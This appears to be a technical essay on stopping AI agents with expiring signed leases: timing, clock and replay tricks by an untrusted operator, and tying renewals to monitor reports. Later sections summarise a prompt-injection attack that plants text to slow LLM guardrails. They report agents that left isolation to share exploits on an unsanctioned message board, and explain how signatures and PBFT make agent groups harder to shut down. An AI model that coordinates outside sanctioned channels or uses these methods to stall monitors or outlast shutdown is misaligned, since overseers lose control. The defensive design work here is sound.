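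The manager's software would grant an agent a lease, a signed permission to act until a set time. The agent must stop when the lease ends unless a renewal has arrived. The manager stops the agent by telling her software not to renew the lease, so there is no stop order for the operator to drop. She also knows when the agent will have stopped, even if it can't confirm this, and can safely start a replacement after that time. Forced inclusion could get a stop order onto a ledger, but on Arbitrum One that might take 24 hours.

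Short leases need frequent renewals, but these add little load. In Gray and Cheriton's model of a file server, a 10-second term reduced the traffic needed to keep copies up to date to 10% of what it was when computers checked every time. Total server traffic was only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired. Those figures assume that no two computers share a file, and they are based on measurements from a single 1980s computer. If 1,000 agents each renew every 20 seconds, they send a total of 50 renewals a second.

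Gray and Cheriton claim that failures slow their system down but never make it incorrect, though they exclude Byzantine failures. An untrusted operator can cause such failures, so each renewal also needs a signature, the agent's name and a sequence number.

### How long the agent keeps running

Suppose the manager's software signs a renewal every 20 seconds, and each is valid for 60 seconds from signing. If the operator cuts the connection just after a renewal, the agent can keep running for 60 seconds, but if the cut comes just before the next renewal, the agent has only 40 seconds left because its latest permission is already 20 seconds old. In general, with a lease of L seconds and renewals every r seconds, the agent can keep running for between L − r and L seconds after the cut.

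If each permission lasts 60 seconds and is renewed every 20, the agent can lose one renewal without pausing, but not two in a row. A permission signed at 12:00:00 ends at 12:01:00. If the 12:00:20 renewal is lost, the 12:00:40 one still arrives in time. If both are lost, the next one is signed at 12:01:00, just as the old permission ends, and the agent has to pause until it arrives. Renewing every 18 seconds would solve this, because the third renewal would be sent at 12:00:54 and have six seconds to arrive.

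Clock errors can make the agent run too long. If its clock is two seconds slow, it stops two seconds late. Gray and Cheriton include an allowance for this in their formula for the time the holder can actually use:

t_c = max(0, t_s − (m + 2p) − ε).

Here t_s is the term granted, m is the message's travel time, p is the time each side needs to process it, and ε is the allowance for clock error. With a 60-second term, 0.3 seconds of travel, 0.1 seconds of processing on each side and a two-second allowance for clock error, the agent can use 57.5 seconds. An operator that delays the renewal increases m, which can only shorten the usable time.

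This protection disappears if the agent counts the 60 seconds from the renewal's arrival. The manager's software signs 180 renewals an hour, but the operator could keep the agent running by delivering only one a minute, in the right order. After an hour, the operator would have 120 unused renewals, enough to keep the agent running for two hours after the manager tried to stop it.

An expiry time in the signed text prevents this if the agent's clock is right. But many computers set their clocks by messages from the network, which the operator may also control. The agent can avoid relying on the time of day:

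1. It sends a renewal request with a fresh random number and starts a timer.
2. The manager's software signs a reply that quotes the number.
3. The agent treats the reply as valid for 60 seconds from when it sent the request, however late the reply arrives.

The software can't have signed the reply before the agent sent the request, so the lease ends at most 60 seconds after signing. The only remaining error is the timer's, which is normally tiny over one minute.

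Actions already under way add more time. If the agent starts a 30-second transfer just before its lease ends, the transfer finishes almost 30 seconds after the lease does.

| Situation | Latest activity after the cut-off |
|---|---|
| Cut-off just before a renewal | 40 seconds |
| Cut-off just after a renewal | 60 seconds |
| The same, with a clock two seconds slow and no allowance | 62 seconds |
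| The same, with a 30-second action begun at the last moment | 92 seconds |

The agent can avoid the last 30 seconds by starting an action only if enough time remains to finish it. As long as renewals arrive promptly, the time left never falls much below 40 seconds, which is enough for a 30-second action. After one lost renewal, the agent may have only 20 seconds left and would have to wait.

An operator that carries the payment instruction could also hold it for an hour and deliver it after the agent has stopped. The instruction should therefore include the lease, and the bank, or the adapter that holds the bank credential, should reject it once the lease has ended. This check also blocks late payments from an agent that ignores its own lease.

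### Making renewals depend on the alerts

If the manager's software renews the lease unconditionally, the operator can keep a misbehaving agent running by dropping every alert and delivering every renewal. The software should renew only after it has received the latest numbered report from each monitoring program, so that the lease runs out if the operator drops a report.

The manager can't sign a renewal every 20 seconds herself, so her software does it, and she needs a way to tell the software to stop without going through the operator. The lease doesn't replace checks on individual payments, such as those by LogAct's voters. It shows that the manager's software renewed the agent's permission to act within the last minute, but not that anybody looked at a particular payment.

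### When a halt is the better failure

Leases let the operator halt the agent whenever it likes by withholding renewals for up to a minute. It could already stall payments by withholding votes, but now it can also stop work that needs no messages from other agents, such as sorting invoices on the firm's own computer.

Halting is usually better when a wrong action would do serious, irreversible harm and waiting would do little. Suppose a stalled payment costs the firms $50 an hour in late fees, while a wrong payment loses $10,000. The lease is then worth using if it prevents at least one wrong payment for every 200 hours of halts. For an agent that controls the cooling of a medicine shipment, halting could be the more dangerous failure. When its lease expires, that agent should switch to a safe routine, such as holding the last approved temperature, rather than shut down.

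A halt can also cause the wrong payment it was meant to prevent. In the ledger example, the supplier's agent could collect the $10,000 at noon on Friday unless the buyer's agent had filed a dispute. If the buyer's agent needs a lease to file one, an operator bribed by the supplier can halt it on Thursday and let the deadline pass. The firms should require a lease for payments but not for disputes, since a mistaken dispute only delays the payment.

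Frequent halts also tempt people to switch the check off, much as browser makers chose to fail open because networks were unreliable. Sending a copy of each renewal by a second, independent route makes halts rarer. The extra copy doesn't let the agent run any longer after the manager stops renewing, because both copies carry the same expiry time.

### One checker for every message

Even an attacker with no control over the network can delay approvals by keeping the guardrail busy. A guardrail is a program that checks each proposed action or message before it goes through, and many agents now have one. Some guardrails are language models that write out an analysis before giving a verdict, and the agent has to wait for that verdict.

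*From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that plants text in material agents read, such as web pages and files, to make the guardrail's analysis far longer. The team developed the text on one small open model and tested it on eight models, including that one. Thettack made the guardrails write 13 to 63 times as much as usual, while six earlier attacks produced at most 1.2 times the usual output on the model used for comparison. Most of the models tested are no longer current, and the study doesn't show how well the newest ones resist the attack.

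The team also attacked a group of agents built with LangGraph, a toolkit for multi-agent systems, in which a guardrail checked the messages between agents. The worst check took 730.8 seconds, 148 times as long as normal. The average slowdown was 10.3 times when the attack text arrived in a tool's result, 8 times when it was in another agent's message, and 1.6 times when it was in the user's instructions.

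The effect on the group depended on how the agents were connected:

- When one agent passed a document to three specialists, it triggered three slow checks.
- When four agents worked in a chain, the delays at each step added up.
- When four workers under a supervisor shared one guardrail, a single slow check held up the others. The group completed 23.3% less work, and the unaffected workers waited 113 to 146 seconds.

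Those waits are longer than a 60-second lease. If the same guardrail also had to approve lease renewals, one planted document could halt every agent that depended on it. The renewal software should therefore run separately, and each agent should have its own queue and a limit on its guardrail time. The team didn't test this arrangement, and the attacked agent would still have to wait.

Zhou and colleagues tested three defences. The first was a filter that looks for malicious instructions. It gave the planted text a risk score below 0.001, compared with 1.0 for a typical attack, probably because the text was fluent and resembled a safety analysis.

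The second was a limit on the guardrail's time or output, which again requires a choice between failing open and failing closed. On ten shopping tasks, the attack raised the average check from 1.28 to 35.28 seconds. The team then set a 30-second limit and tried both rules. When the agent was allowed to proceed after a timeout, 17 checks timed out, and in one task it submitted a payment after 10 of its 11 steps had timed out. When a timeout blocked the action instead, the agent lost 34 of its 55 actions and completed three tasks, compared with five without an attack. With so few tasks, the drop from five to three could be chance, but the blocked actions show that the attack can stop most of what an agent tries to do.

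The third defence was a more capable guardrail. Zhou and colleagues report that stronger models can write even longer analyses because they follow the planted structure more closely, but their results are mixed. In the shopping test, the attack slowed GPT-4o mini by a factor of 27.6 but DeepSeek-R1, a model built for longer reasoning, by a factor of only 6.9.

A guardrail trained to give short verdicts may be a better option. One such model resisted the planted text until the team also forced it to write past its usual stopping point. An attacker who can only plant text presumably couldn't do that. The firms could also set different timeout rules for different actions, so that if a check is late, the agent can still read a delivery schedule but can't send $10,000.

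### Agents that somebody wants to stop

So far, an interruption has counted as a failure because the firms want their agents to finish the job, but overseers want the interruption when agents are working together on something they shouldn't.

Wijk and colleagues report that in the OpenAI test, about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. Agents accidentally deleted one another's work and suspected one another of being impostors, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents reportedly shared exploits with each other through a messaging board*. Some proposed signing their posts, and by 13 July at least 19 agents had published keys for this purpose.

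Signatures protect such a group from impostors as well as they protect the four firms, even when the impostor is an overseer who posts a false message to disrupt the group. The group can also keep working from spare copies if somebody deletes the original, and send messages by a second route if somebody closes the first.

Agreement protocols can also make a group of agents harder to stop. A group of four that uses PBFT keeps working after an overseer shuts down any one agent, including the leader, so the overseer has to shut down two to stop the group. In a group of 100, the overseer has to shut down 34.

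OpenAI plans to train its models to distrust instructions that other agents send outside approved channels, according to *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack* (Kovacs, 2026). This training could make unsanctioned groups less likely to form, but it depends on the models behaving as trained.

Leases can work without the agents' cooperation if the services the agents use enforce them. If the bank and the file server accept only requests with a current lease, and the agents can't reach the renewal software, the overseer can let every lease expire without finding each agent or closing each channel. The agents could still exchange signed messages, but they could no longer make payments through the bank or change files on the server. They could still use any service that doesn't check for a lease, so the overseer has to know which services the agents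 can reach.
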